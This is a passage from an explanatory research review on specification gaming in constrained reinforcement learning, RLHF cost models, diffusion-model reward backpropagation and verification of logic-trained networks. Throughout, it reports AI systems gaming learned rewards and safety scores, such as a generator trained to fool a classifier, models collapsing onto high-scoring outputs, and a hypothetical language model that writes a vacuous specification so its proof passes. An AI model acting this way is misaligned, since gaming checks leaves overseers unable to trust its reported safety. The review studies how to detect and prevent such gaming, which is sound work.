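|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 10.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| Business listings | 23.6 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
| Map searches | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 30.0 |

On map searches, training with the surrogate violated the real constraint almost as much as training without any constraint. On the reoffending data, the last network from surrogate training violated the constraint by 12.8 points on the training data, compared with 11.5 for the unconstrained network. If the surrogate never understates the true cost, these networks must have violated the surrogate constraint too, so this looks like a failure to enforce the constraint rather than gaming. Errors and violations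 swung back and forth during training on the reoffending data, which may explain why the last network did badly.

The business listings show a disadvantage of aiming for the exact limit. Both methods met the constraints on the training data, but the true-count method missed them by 9 points on new data because some countries had few examples. The surrogate method was stricter than necessary, and that margin offset most of the error. The researchers recommend setting a stricter limit than necessary, and mention follow-up work that uses different data for the network and the multipliers.

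They found inconclusive evidence that the proxy-Lagrangian gives better solutions in practice, since it often had a lower error but a larger constraint violation, or the reverse. They still advise against using the surrogate to set the multiplier. In their experience, a simpler version with ordinary multipliers works about as well as the full method, and so does using the single best network instead of a mixture.

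### What the method needs from a safety model

The idea looks promising for the car in fog. The policy follows the gradient of the faulty safety model, which rates the danger of accelerating at 0.09, but actual crashes set the multiplier. Because the car crashes 72 percent of the time, the multiplier keeps rising. When it reaches 11.1, the penalty (0.09 × 11.1) cancels the reward for accelerating, and the crash rate again averages 10 percent. The multiplier compensates for the safety model underestimating the danger by a factor of eight.

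Cotter and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the surrogate never understates the true cost. The correction works here because the faulty model still rates accelerating as more dangerous than braking. The surrogate can misjudge the size of a danger as long as it pushes the policy in the safe direction. If the sensor gave the obstacle a probability of zero, the model's cost for accelerating would be zero too, and no multiplier could turn that into a penalty. If the model rated braking as more dangerous, a rising multiplier would make the car accelerate more.

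The multiplier also depends on how accurately the constraint is measured. In the fairness experiments, the true constraint was a count over labelled data that the researchers already had. For a car, it is a count of crashes, which a designer would want to collect in a simulator. Rare accidents take many drives to measure. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 drives, a policy that crashes ten times as often would still complete 100 test drives without a crash 90 percent of the time. The multiplier also won't respond to a kind of accident that nobody counts.

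Still, of the constrained methods, this one addresses gaming most directly, because it feeds measured safety back into training. If a policy lowers modelled cost by exploiting an error in the model, the multiplier does not fall until measured cost falls too.

### Learned costs in language models

Developers train a second network to estimate whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because nobody can write a formula for it. This extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that beyond a certain point, optimizing against the reward model raises its score but makes the answers worse. They judged the answers with a separate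 "gold" reward model instead of people, and note that this leaves out a further error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people really want.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a safety constraint to this procedure. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They then trained the language model to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. A multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward, and they adjusted it during training using a moving average of the cost model's scores.

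The original aim was for every answer to have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost instead. This lets very harmless answers offset a very harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which satisfies the constraint.

The researchers compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This supports the claim that a constraint saves the designer from tuning a weight. It doesn't show whether the policy exploits the cost model under either method.

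Human judgments of the answers are a better test of that. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, in three rounds. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 percent of its answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful before training and 2.45 percent afterwards. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, so it hadn't become harmless by refusing everything. If the model had mainly learned to exploit errors in the cost model, the human labels would not have improved this much.

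The result doesn't show that the constraint alone prevented gaming, because each round began with new human labels and a new cost model. From the second round, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. These updates would repair many of the errors that a policy had started to exploit. The cost models classified 95.6 percent of test answers correctly in the first round, but 84.5 and 85.9 percent in the next two. Training may have moved the policy towards answers that are harder to judge, or the new prompts may have been harder. Testing the first cost model on answers from the policy trained against it would help distinguish these explanations, but the reported accuracies are for each round's own model.

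Later work has mostly changed the form of the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence instead of just on average in the training sample. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for harmless answers to offset harmful ones. The method that paper itself proposes leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

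Confidence bounds of this kind account for chance variation in the cost model's scores, but not for its consistent errors. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint with high confidence by producing more answers whose harm the cost model consistently underestimates. Chittepu and colleagues plot helpfulness against harmfulness using their own trained models to score both, so the plots would look equally good if the policy had learned to exploit those models. The same is true of a comparison in *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents lower scores from a fixed cost model as evidence that constrained training made answers less harmful.

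None of these studies tracks a cost model's scores against independent judgements of harm during a single training run. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that strong optimisation can turn small errors in a reward model into systematic exploitation. A cost model learns from the same kind of human comparisons, so it probably has the same weakness, but a constraint also reduces the optimisation pressure on the cost model once the average cost is low enough. It is still unclear how these two effects balance.

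### A limit on the score itself

Moskovitz and colleagues instead used constraints to stop training from raising reward model scores past the point where they are useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety as a stand-in for human judgement.

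Training on either reward alone first raised and then lowered the independent measure. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of their values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers estimated that combination by fitting a surface to the results of ten runs.

They then trained the model to hold each reward at its proxy point while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. The multipliers in this version can be negative, so training raises a reward that is too low and lowers one that is too high. An ordinary safety constraint doesn't correct in both directions. Its multiplier can't go below zero, so modelled cost can fall to an implausibly low level without training pushing it back up.

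Over five random seeds, this method did better on the independent measure than ordinary training with a tuned, fixed weighting of the rewards. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse. A version that kept maximising the rewards but capped them at their proxy points did less well, probably because its conflicting goals made training unstable.

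This is good evidence that a constraint can prevent over-optimisation, at least for one small model and one task. But the protection depends on knowing where to set the limit, and the researchers needed the independent measure to find it. They also tried a version that adjusts the limits during a single run by checking the independent measure from time to time. This took much less computation but needed at least as much access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested has this weakness. As with the proxy-Lagrangian, the constraint works because something outside the learned score controls it.

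### Costs that come from the simulator

Experiments on constrained reinforcement learning usually run in simulators that can detect every collision. If the simulator's cost is used for both training and the final score, an agent can exceed the limit but can't appear safer than it is. A low violation count is then evidence that the algorithm enforces limits well, but it provides no evidence about whether the policy would exploit a faulty cost.

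Safe reinforcement learning algorithms normally seem to need the true cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) presents a method that never needs it, and describes this as a difference from existing algorithms. A designer writes a rule in ordinary language, a language model helps to predict whether the agent's behaviour breaks it, and the multiplier on the safety constraint rises when the predicted total cost exceeds the limit. This makes it easier to add new rules, but any mistake in the predictions can also distort the multiplier.

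Experiments with simulator costs can still reveal errors in the critic, which many algorithms train to predict future costs. Its predictions can be wrong even when each individual cost is right. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes the poor performance of Lagrangian methods under strict limits to inaccurate critics. Moskovitz and colleagues had a similar problem early in training, when bad estimates made violated constraints appear satisfied, or satisfied ones appear violated. They fixed it by updating the multipliers with the totals from actual episodes.

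An experimenter could look for gaming by training the agent on a cost from a deliberately faulty sensor and scoring it with the simulator's cost, much as Leike and colleagues used a hidden score. In a second group of agents, the simulator's cost could set the multiplier while the policy still trains on the faulty cost. This would also test the proxy-Lagrangian on a kind of error it hasn't yet been tested on.

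## Does a gradient through the specification make gaming worse?

A gradient through a safety specification shows which changes would raise the policy's score, including changes the policy has never tried. This should help the policy find any flaw in the specification sooner. Experiments on image generators support this, but generators also game their scores when trained without such a gradient. The gradient seems to affect how quickly gaming happens more than whether it can happen.

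### Learning from the score or from its slope

Suppose two learners are trained against the same flawed safety model. One receives only a score for each thing it tries, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other also receives the gradient of that score, as in training with semantic loss.

Suppose the safety model wrongly rates one of the car's manoeuvres as perfectly safe, and the policy currently chooses that manoeuvre once in 1,000 attempts. The score-only learner gets no information about the manoeuvre until it tries it, and has a 37 percent chance of not trying it in its first 1,000 attempts. The learner with the gradient gets a push towards the manoeuvre at the first step, because the safety model scores every action, but the push is small because it is proportional to the manoeuvre's probability. Averaged over many attempts, the score-only learner gets exactly the same push, so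 the gradient removes the dependence on luck.

This advantage grows with the number of things a learner can change. Suppose the output is d numbers and the score has gradient g. A score-only learner can estimate g by adding random noise ε to the output and multiplying the change in score by ε. If the score is linear, this estimate is (g·ε)ε. With standard normal noise, it is right on average, but its mean squared error is (d + 1)|g|², so the learner has to average about d + 1 attempts before the error is as small as the gradient itself. That hardly matters for a car with five actions, but a 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values and would need about that many attempts.

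A slope only describes the immediate surroundings, however, so the gradient learner can get stuck where the score is flat. Under Łukasiewicz's "and", conditions with truth values of 0.4 and 0.5 combine to give 0, with no gradient. A score-only learner could treat the two values as probabilities and independently draw each condition as true or false. It would satisfy both 20 percent of the time and could reinforce those attempts. It would then be maximising the same probability that semantic loss uses. A flat region therefore keeps the gradient learner away from the intended solution as well as from any loophole on the far side.

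### Backpropagation through an image generator

Image generators are the best-studied case. A diffusion model starts with random noise and uses a network to remove some of it at each of about 50 steps, until an image remains. Developers often fine-tune such a model to raise the score its images get from a second network, which may, for example, predict how attractive the images will look to people.

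One way to do this is with a policy gradient. A method called DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to above-average scores more probable. It needs only the score of the finished image.

Two 2023 papers showed that training could also use the gradient of the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Both methods backpropagate from the score through the scoring network to the image, then through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Storing every intermediate result for 50 denoising steps would take about a terabyte of memory. AlignProp reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training a small set of added weights and recomputing most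 intermediate results when needed.

The gradient made training much faster. Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach 2.8 on a score trained on human preferences, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) concludes that differentiable methods are clearly faster and often end with better results.

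But backpropagating through more steps doesn't always give better results. DRaFT can backpropagate through all the denoising steps or only the last few. On another version of the human preference score, the original model got 0.270. Backpropagating through the last 5 steps raised this to 0.350, while using all 50 raised it only to 0.303. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grew extremely large over long chains, which probably disrupted training.

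Some methods avoid the long chain by scoring a rough prediction of the finished image partway through. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the resulting gradients vary little from sample to sample but are severely biased at the noisiest steps. Gradient estimates from scores alone are unbiased but vary increasingly towards the end of the process. A learner that receives an exact gradient is therefore an idealisation.

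### Better images, then identical ones

Some of the improvement was real. When Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare images from AlignProp and DDPO, people preferred the quality of AlignProp's images 82 percent of the time and judged them a better match for the text 64 percent of the time. If the gradient had mainly helped the generator exploit the scoring network, people would not have preferred AlignProp's images.

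Stronger optimisation made the images lose variety. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through every step, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. They prevented this by backpropagating through a random number of steps each time. Clark and colleagues also found that images improved at first but later became nearly identical. Randomly disabling up to 95 percent of the connections in the scoring network didn't help. Rewarding variety made the images more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make them look overly stylised.

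Their results also show how much of a gain carries over to a different score. Training directly on the human preference score raised it by 0.084 with their most efficient method. Training on PickScore, another network that predicts human preferences, raised the human preference score by only 0.018, about a fifth as much. Some of the difference is expected because the two networks learned from different people's choices. The rest could be due to features that raise one network's score without appealing to people in general.

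Two other experiments by Clark and colleagues are more closely related to safety. In the first, they trained a generator to avoid images in which an object detector found people. Before training, most pictures of a farmers' market had people in the background, and afterwards the pictures contained only vegetables. In the second, they deliberately trained a generator to fool an image classifier. Given prompts such as "bear" or "mouse", it learned to produce animals with the right shape but cat-like textures, which the classifier labelled as cats. A gradient through a perception network can therefore produce either the intended change or a deceptive one. The detector's score alone wouldn't distinguish a picture without people from a picture of people it can't recognise.

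### Comparisons at equal scores

A policy that learns faster will seem to game the specification more after a fixed amount of training because it has made more progress. To find out whether the gradient itself makes gaming worse, we would need to compare policies trained with and without it at the same score.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison between reinforcement learning methods in *Explore or Converge?*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, until its aesthetic score was about 6.0, then measured qualities they had not trained it on. DPOK is a policy-gradient method that penalizes drift from the original model. SGPO, the paper's own method, rewards different things at different stages of denoising. Higher is better in every column.

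| Model | Aesthetic score (trained) | Variety | PickScore | ImageReward | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 0.646 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.643 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.653 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 |

With DDPO and DPOK, the aesthetic score used for training rose while all three independent preference scores fell. This fits the definition of specification gaming, though the independent scores also come from learned networks. Neither method used a gradient through the aesthetic score, and the gain was only half a point on a ten-point scale.

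The comparison doesn't include direct backpropagation. *VARD* (2025) compares its own method with two backpropagation methods and reports that its own resisted reward hacking better than either. However, the version it tested against them was penalized for drifting from the original model, and it also beat the version without that penalty, so the penalty might explain the difference.

Theory gives some reason to expect direct backpropagation and policy gradients to produce similar results at equal scores. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, note that the two methods estimate the same gradient on average for the same random denoising process. They chose policy gradients, and their reward still kept rising after image quality levelled off, so they used a separate quality measure to decide when to stop.

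But methods that reach the same score can still produce different outcomes if they use the score differently. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which images to learn from during reinforcement learning. Learning from images with similar scores preserved much more variety than learning from images with widely different scores. Differences in noise between the two kinds of gradient could have a similar effect.

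### Does maximising a score force collapse?

Clark and colleagues blame reward hacking on deficiencies in the scores. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that it follows from maximising the expected score, however good the score is. If a model produces image x with probability p(x), its expected score is

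E[r] = Σ p(x) r(x)

An average can't exceed the highest score it includes. If one image has the highest score, the average reaches its maximum only when every output is that image. Randomly disabling part of the scoring network doesn't prevent this, because the result is another score with its own best image.

The argument applies equally to policy gradients and direct backpropagation. It assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't show how soon a collapse will happen.

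Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety, and in that sense the two explanations are compatible. The objective explains why a generator settles on one image, while flaws in the score help explain why that image may be bad. A generator that always produced the same excellent image would have lost variety without exploiting any error in the score.

The argument has a different consequence for a logical rule, because many outputs can share the top score. In the car example, doing nothing and braking both have a modelled safety of 1, so any mixture of them is optimal and the rule does not force the policy to settle on one. But a manoeuvre that the rule wrongly rates as perfectly safe also scores 1, so the rule does not steer the policy away from it.

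### Penalties for drifting from the original model

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

E[r] − α × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original one. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the solution: the new probability of x is proportional to its original probability times e^(r(x)/α).

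This solution can still favour a flawed image, although it doesn't collapse onto a single one. Suppose a bad image scores 1 point more than a good one, but the original model produces the bad image 1,000 times less often. With α = 1, the new model still produces the good image about 370 times as often as the bad one, but with α = 0.1 it produces the bad image about 22 times as often as the good one. The penalty protects against outputs the original model rarely produced, as long as α is large compared with the error in the score.

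Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mainly slowed hacking. When runs with and without it reached similar scores, the images showed similar flaws. They judged this by eye, and the table above partly contradicts it, since DPOK preserved more variety than DDPO at nearly the same aesthetic score. But DPOK did worse on ImageReward, so its penalty did not preserve every quality. *iADD* (2026) also found that a penalty reduced hacking, but its own method achieved a better balance between reward and variety without one.

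He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, object that penalising every image also slows useful learning. They penalise only images whose scores look suspicious. To measure suspicion, they take the share of the batch that an image beats on the trained score and subtract the average share that it beats on two other scores. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the trained score, but only 30 and 40 percent on the others, gets a suspicion value of 0.60. They report that penalising roughly the most suspicious 10 percent of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. As with the proxy-Lagrangian, the protection comes from measures that the policy isn't trained to maximise, and the method would miss an error that all three scores share.

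After training, Clark and colleagues scaled down the weights that fine-tuning had added, which moved the generator partway back to the original model. This preserved a second preference score better than either stopping training early or adding a KL penalty. Jena and colleagues criticise both scaling and KL penalties for acting on every denoising step, because the early steps determine most of the variety in the outputs. Their method relies more on the original model in the early steps and more on the fine-tuned model in the later ones.

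### From learned scores to written rules

Most of these scores are learned networks, not logical rules. A learned network can be wrong about any image unlike its training examples, and optimisation tends to produce such images. A rule with a handful of symbols has far fewer inputs, and people can read it. The evidence on images therefore applies best to the perception network that supplies the symbols. The policy may find many small changes that hide an obstacle if the gradient passes through a camera image or a trainable sensor, but it has few flaws to exploit if the sensors are frozen and the gradient reaches only the probabilities of five actions.

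Written rules can be gamed too. Liang and colleagues trained generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the composition its prompt asks for. One generator's score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. Training on GenEval alone often produced images with the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds, which the rules don't cover. They found this hacking more severe than with learned preference scores, and it could appear very early. Adding a human preference score produced richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but it could return if training ran long enough.

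GenEval isn't differentiable, so Liang and colleagues used policy gradients. The generators exploited what the rules left out, even without a gradient through them. Of these results, theirs is probably the closest to training against a safety specification with a missing rule.

### Gradients through a learned model of the world

In a probabilistic logic shield, the gradient doesn't pass through the driving environment, so a policy has to drive into the fog before it can learn from the higher rewards there.

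A learned dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so a planner can use it to compare sequences of actions without carrying them out. If the network is differentiable, the planner can also adjust the actions by following the gradient of a predicted safety score back through the predicted states. That gradient can lead the planner towards states where the safety model is wrong and actions whose effects the dynamics model mispredicts.

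A planner exploits prediction errors even without a gradient, because it picks whichever plan the model rates highest. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed. The top-rated of 10 plans is overrated by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.2. A more thorough search therefore tends to choose a plan with a larger error. A gradient makes the search more thorough, because the planner can use it to adjust a plan in ways that increase the error.

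Researchers commonly train several dynamics models and distrust plans on which the models disagree. Researchers also plan only a few steps before observing the real state again, keep plans close to recorded behaviour, and collect new data where the planner tends to go. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake, and a short look-ahead would miss a danger like the one at the crossroads. Collecting data about a dangerous mistake may require a real accident.

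### Gaming without a gradient

Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on the boat race, and the models gamed the score even though no gradient passed through it. A learner can game a score without such a gradient if the score rises with the flawed behaviour and the learner tries that behaviour often enough to reinforce it.

Formal verification is an even clearer case, because a proof checker only accepts or rejects. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write a sorting program, a specification of what sorting means, and a proof that the program meets it. The model could specify that the output must be in ascending order but omit the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. Training that rewarded accepted proofs would reinforce this answer as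 strongly as a real sorting program. The example shows that such a loophole can exist, but not how often models would use it.

### When is a score impossible to game?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer could safely optimise an imperfect score. They call a score and the true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, raising the score never lowers the true reward.

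One of their examples is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better, so the score is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse overall.

That safety disappears once policies can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy can be any set of action probabilities, an unhackable score must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two must be constant. The reason is that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum,

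J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Two such sums that disagree even slightly about the size of differences will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The car shows how. Suppose the safety model ranks three actions correctly but overrates turning.

| Policy | Modelled safety | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|
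| Always brake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always turn | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Always accelerate | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Brake half the time, accelerate half the time | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Among the first three policies, measured safety rises with modelled safety. But switching from the last policy to always turning raises modelled safety from 0.64 to 0.80 and lowers measured safety from 0.64 to 0.50.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies with nearly the best possible score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. However, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable score exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers deterministic policies, but the networks in this field normally output probabilities.

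The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. Some logical rules depend on the past, such as "after a warning light, stop before the next junction". A designer can often add "the warning light has come on" to the state so that the theorem applies. The theorem also applies if the designer blocks forbidden actions completely, because the policy can still mix the actions that remain.

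If a logical specification has complete rules and perfect sensors, modelled and true safety are the same function, and the policy has nothing to exploit. One missing rule is enough to make them differ. For example, if the rules forbid accelerating towards an obstacle but not coasting into it, a policy that brakes half the time and accelerates the other half can raise its modelled safety from 0.5 to 1 by always coasting instead. If coasting always ends in a crash and braking never does, its measured safety falls from 0.5 to 0.

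Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how training moves from one policy to another, so the theorem holds with or without a gradient. They also stress that a hackable score won't necessarily be hacked, citing experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. They advise restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. A limit on training steps has to be much tighter when the gradient passes through the score, as shown by the AlignProp model that collapsed within two passes.

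## How can gaming be detected when the specification reports success?

A policy that games its specification can get the same perfect modelled safety score as a safe policy, so a designer needs evidence beyond that score. The designer can alter the rule and see whether the score changes, or try to prove that the policy obeys the rule for every input. The designer can also compare the score with a measure that training never used, or plant a known error in the safety model and see whether training exploits it. Each of these checks misses some kinds of gaming.

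### Changing part of the rule

Engineers who check computer hardware encountered vacuous satisfaction long before anyone trained networks on logical rules. They use model checkers, programs that test whether every possible run of a design obeys a formula. A design can pass because the situation the formula describes never arises. Beer and colleagues developed vacuity detection for this problem in the 1990s, Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a broader class of formulas, and later papers such as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) refined it. The basic test replaces part of the formula and checks the design again. If no replacement changes the verdict, that part had no effect and the design passed vacuously.

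When a part of the formula occurs only once, the engineer needs to try only the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, because a policy that passes with that replacement would also pass with any other. For example, in the rule "in every state, if there is an obstacle ahead, do not accelerate", replacing "do not accelerate" with "false" gives a rule that holds only if there is never an obstacle. Replacing "there is an obstacle ahead" with "true" gives "never accelerate".

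A trained network rarely obeys a rule in every state, so comparing percentages makes more sense. Suppose a designer tests four cars in 1,000 states, 200 of which contain an obstacle. The table shows how often each rule holds, based on the obstacles each car itself reports.

| Car | Original rule (%) | "Do not accelerate" replaced by "false" (%) | "Obstacle" replaced by "true" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
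| Brakes only for real obstacles | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Never reports an obstacle, always accelerates | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reports obstacles correctly, never accelerates | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Reports obstacles in the wrong 200 states and brakes there | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The altered rules expose the second and third cars. The fourth has the same figures as the first, because the test can't detect a wrong grounding. Finding that error requires independent labels for the obstacles.

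Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, measured how often each part of a two-part rule about MNIST digits held vacuously, that is, because its condition was not met. The first part says that if the even digits together get a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the right answer must get at least three times as much as the odd digits. The second part swaps "even" and "odd". Since about half the images show even digits, the researchers expected each part to hold vacuously about half the time. They measured overall satisfaction of the rule on images that a search algorithm had altered to try to break it.

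| Logic used in training | Rule holds (%) | Even half vacuous (%) | Odd half vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25.2 | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| DL2 | 72.4 | 17.0 | 90.5 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 77.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Gödel | 89.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 99.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Reichenbach | 99.9 | 0 | 100 |

The networks with the best scores gave the even digits a total of at least 0.6, whatever the image showed. (The paper's text has even and odd the other way round, but this is what its formula implies.) Their accuracy was about 91 percent, the same as without the rule. A network can do this without losing accuracy because only its highest output counts as its answer. Shown a 3, it could give 0.25 to "3" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits, which satisfies the rule and still gives the right answer. Measuring accuracy and rule satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

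The Gödel result is a reason not to rely on the gradient of "if, then" alone to detect gaming. In the Gödel version, the gradient never acts directly on a rule's condition, yet both conditions were false in at least 89 percent of cases. Here the conditions and conclusions depend on the same ten outputs, so a gradient step that changes one conclusion also changes both conditions.

### Proving the rule for every input

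*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways to measure whether a network obeys a rule near its test inputs: trying random inputs, running an attack that searches for violations, and using a verifier to prove that none exist. The usual attack starts near a test image and repeatedly changes the pixels, within a set limit, in the direction that raises the rule's loss.

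A low loss on random samples is weak evidence because violations can occupy a tiny part of the input space. Suppose a network breaks a rule only when 30 particular pixels all brighten by more than half the permitted amount. If each pixel changes at random, up or down, this happens about once in a billion billion samples. Random samples can also miss violations when there are far fewer inputs. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* reports that a six-input controller for a gliding drone, trained with DL2 to respond smoothly to small input changes, did so on all random samples but in only 72 percent of cases when an attack searched for violations.

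An attack can miss violations too, because it follows the slope of the loss. A verifier such as Marabou, which doesn't depend on the slope, works on networks whose units output either their input or zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, so a solver can determine whether any permitted input breaks the rule. Marabou eliminates combinations until it finds a violation or has no combinations left. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units, so researchers mostly verify small networks.

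Flinkow and colleagues trained a small digit-reading network with DL2 on the rule that the raw score for the right digit must stay at 3 or more when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack found no violations. They then gave Marabou 30 seconds for each of 500 test images. It found violations that the attack had missed for 283 images, proved the rule for 73, and ran out of time on 144. For changes of up to 0.1, Marabou proved the rule for 495 of the 496 images it finished.

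*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* shows how much the choice of attack matters. The rule required the right digit to keep the highest score when pixels changed by up to 0.2. The researchers attacked each network twice, once with the loss used in its training and once with a loss from their method, quantitative linear logic. The table shows how often the rule held, averaged over five runs.

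| Logic used in training | Random samples (%) | Attack with training loss (%) | Attack with quantitative linear logic (%) | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 94.0 | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Product | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| Quantitative linear logic | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |

The network trained with Gödel's logic seemed to obey the rule almost 95 percent of the time when attacked with Gödel's loss, but an attack with a different loss found more violations. Training may have made violations harder for the Gödel attack to find, or that attack may have been weak from the start. Running the same attack on the network trained without the rule would help separate these explanations. If that network also scored about 95 percent, the attack's weakness would explain the result without any gaming.

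Researchers have no theorem that connects a given loss to the probability of passing verification, so a designer has to run the verifier. Another option is certified training, which can optimise a bound on the worst possible loss instead of the worst loss an attack finds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that certified training gives stronger guarantees than training with a logical loss, but usually for fewer kinds of property.

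Even a complete proof that a network satisfies a rule can't reveal a flaw in the rule itself. A network that gave every digit a score of 10 would always satisfy Flinkow and colleagues' rule without being able to recognize digits. They note this flaw and say that checking the other nine scores would require ten times as many verification queries. A drone controller with a constant output would also satisfy the drone's smoothness rule perfectly. Training on that rule made the drone controller's predictions about five times less accurate.

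A test with photographs of dice in *Quantitative Linear Logic* shows how a stricter rule can change the result. Each photograph shows three faces, exactly one from each opposite pair. The first rule forbids the network from reporting both faces of a pair, so the network can satisfy it by reporting neither. The stricter rule requires the network to report exactly one. A separate network was trained on each rule, with the same logic and settings. The verifier Marabou proved the first rule for 70 percent of test images and the stricter rule for 15 percent. The stricter rule may just be harder to learn, so the difference doesn't show how often the first network used the loophole. However, a designer who had written only the first rule would have seen the 70 percent result without knowing that a stricter rule gave a much lower one.

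A proof also covers only the inputs that the designer can describe. An aircraft collision-avoidance system takes a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, and a rule can cover every combination within set ranges. Nobody can define "there is an obstacle ahead" as a range for each pixel in a camera image, so a proof about a car has to take its sensor's readings as given.

### A measure kept out of training

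A designer can look for flaws in the specification itself by comparing it with a second one that has no influence on training. The second could be a set of rules written by another team, or a check of the camera's readings against radar. If the two scores diverge during training, that suggests gaming, as it does when modelled and measured safety diverge.

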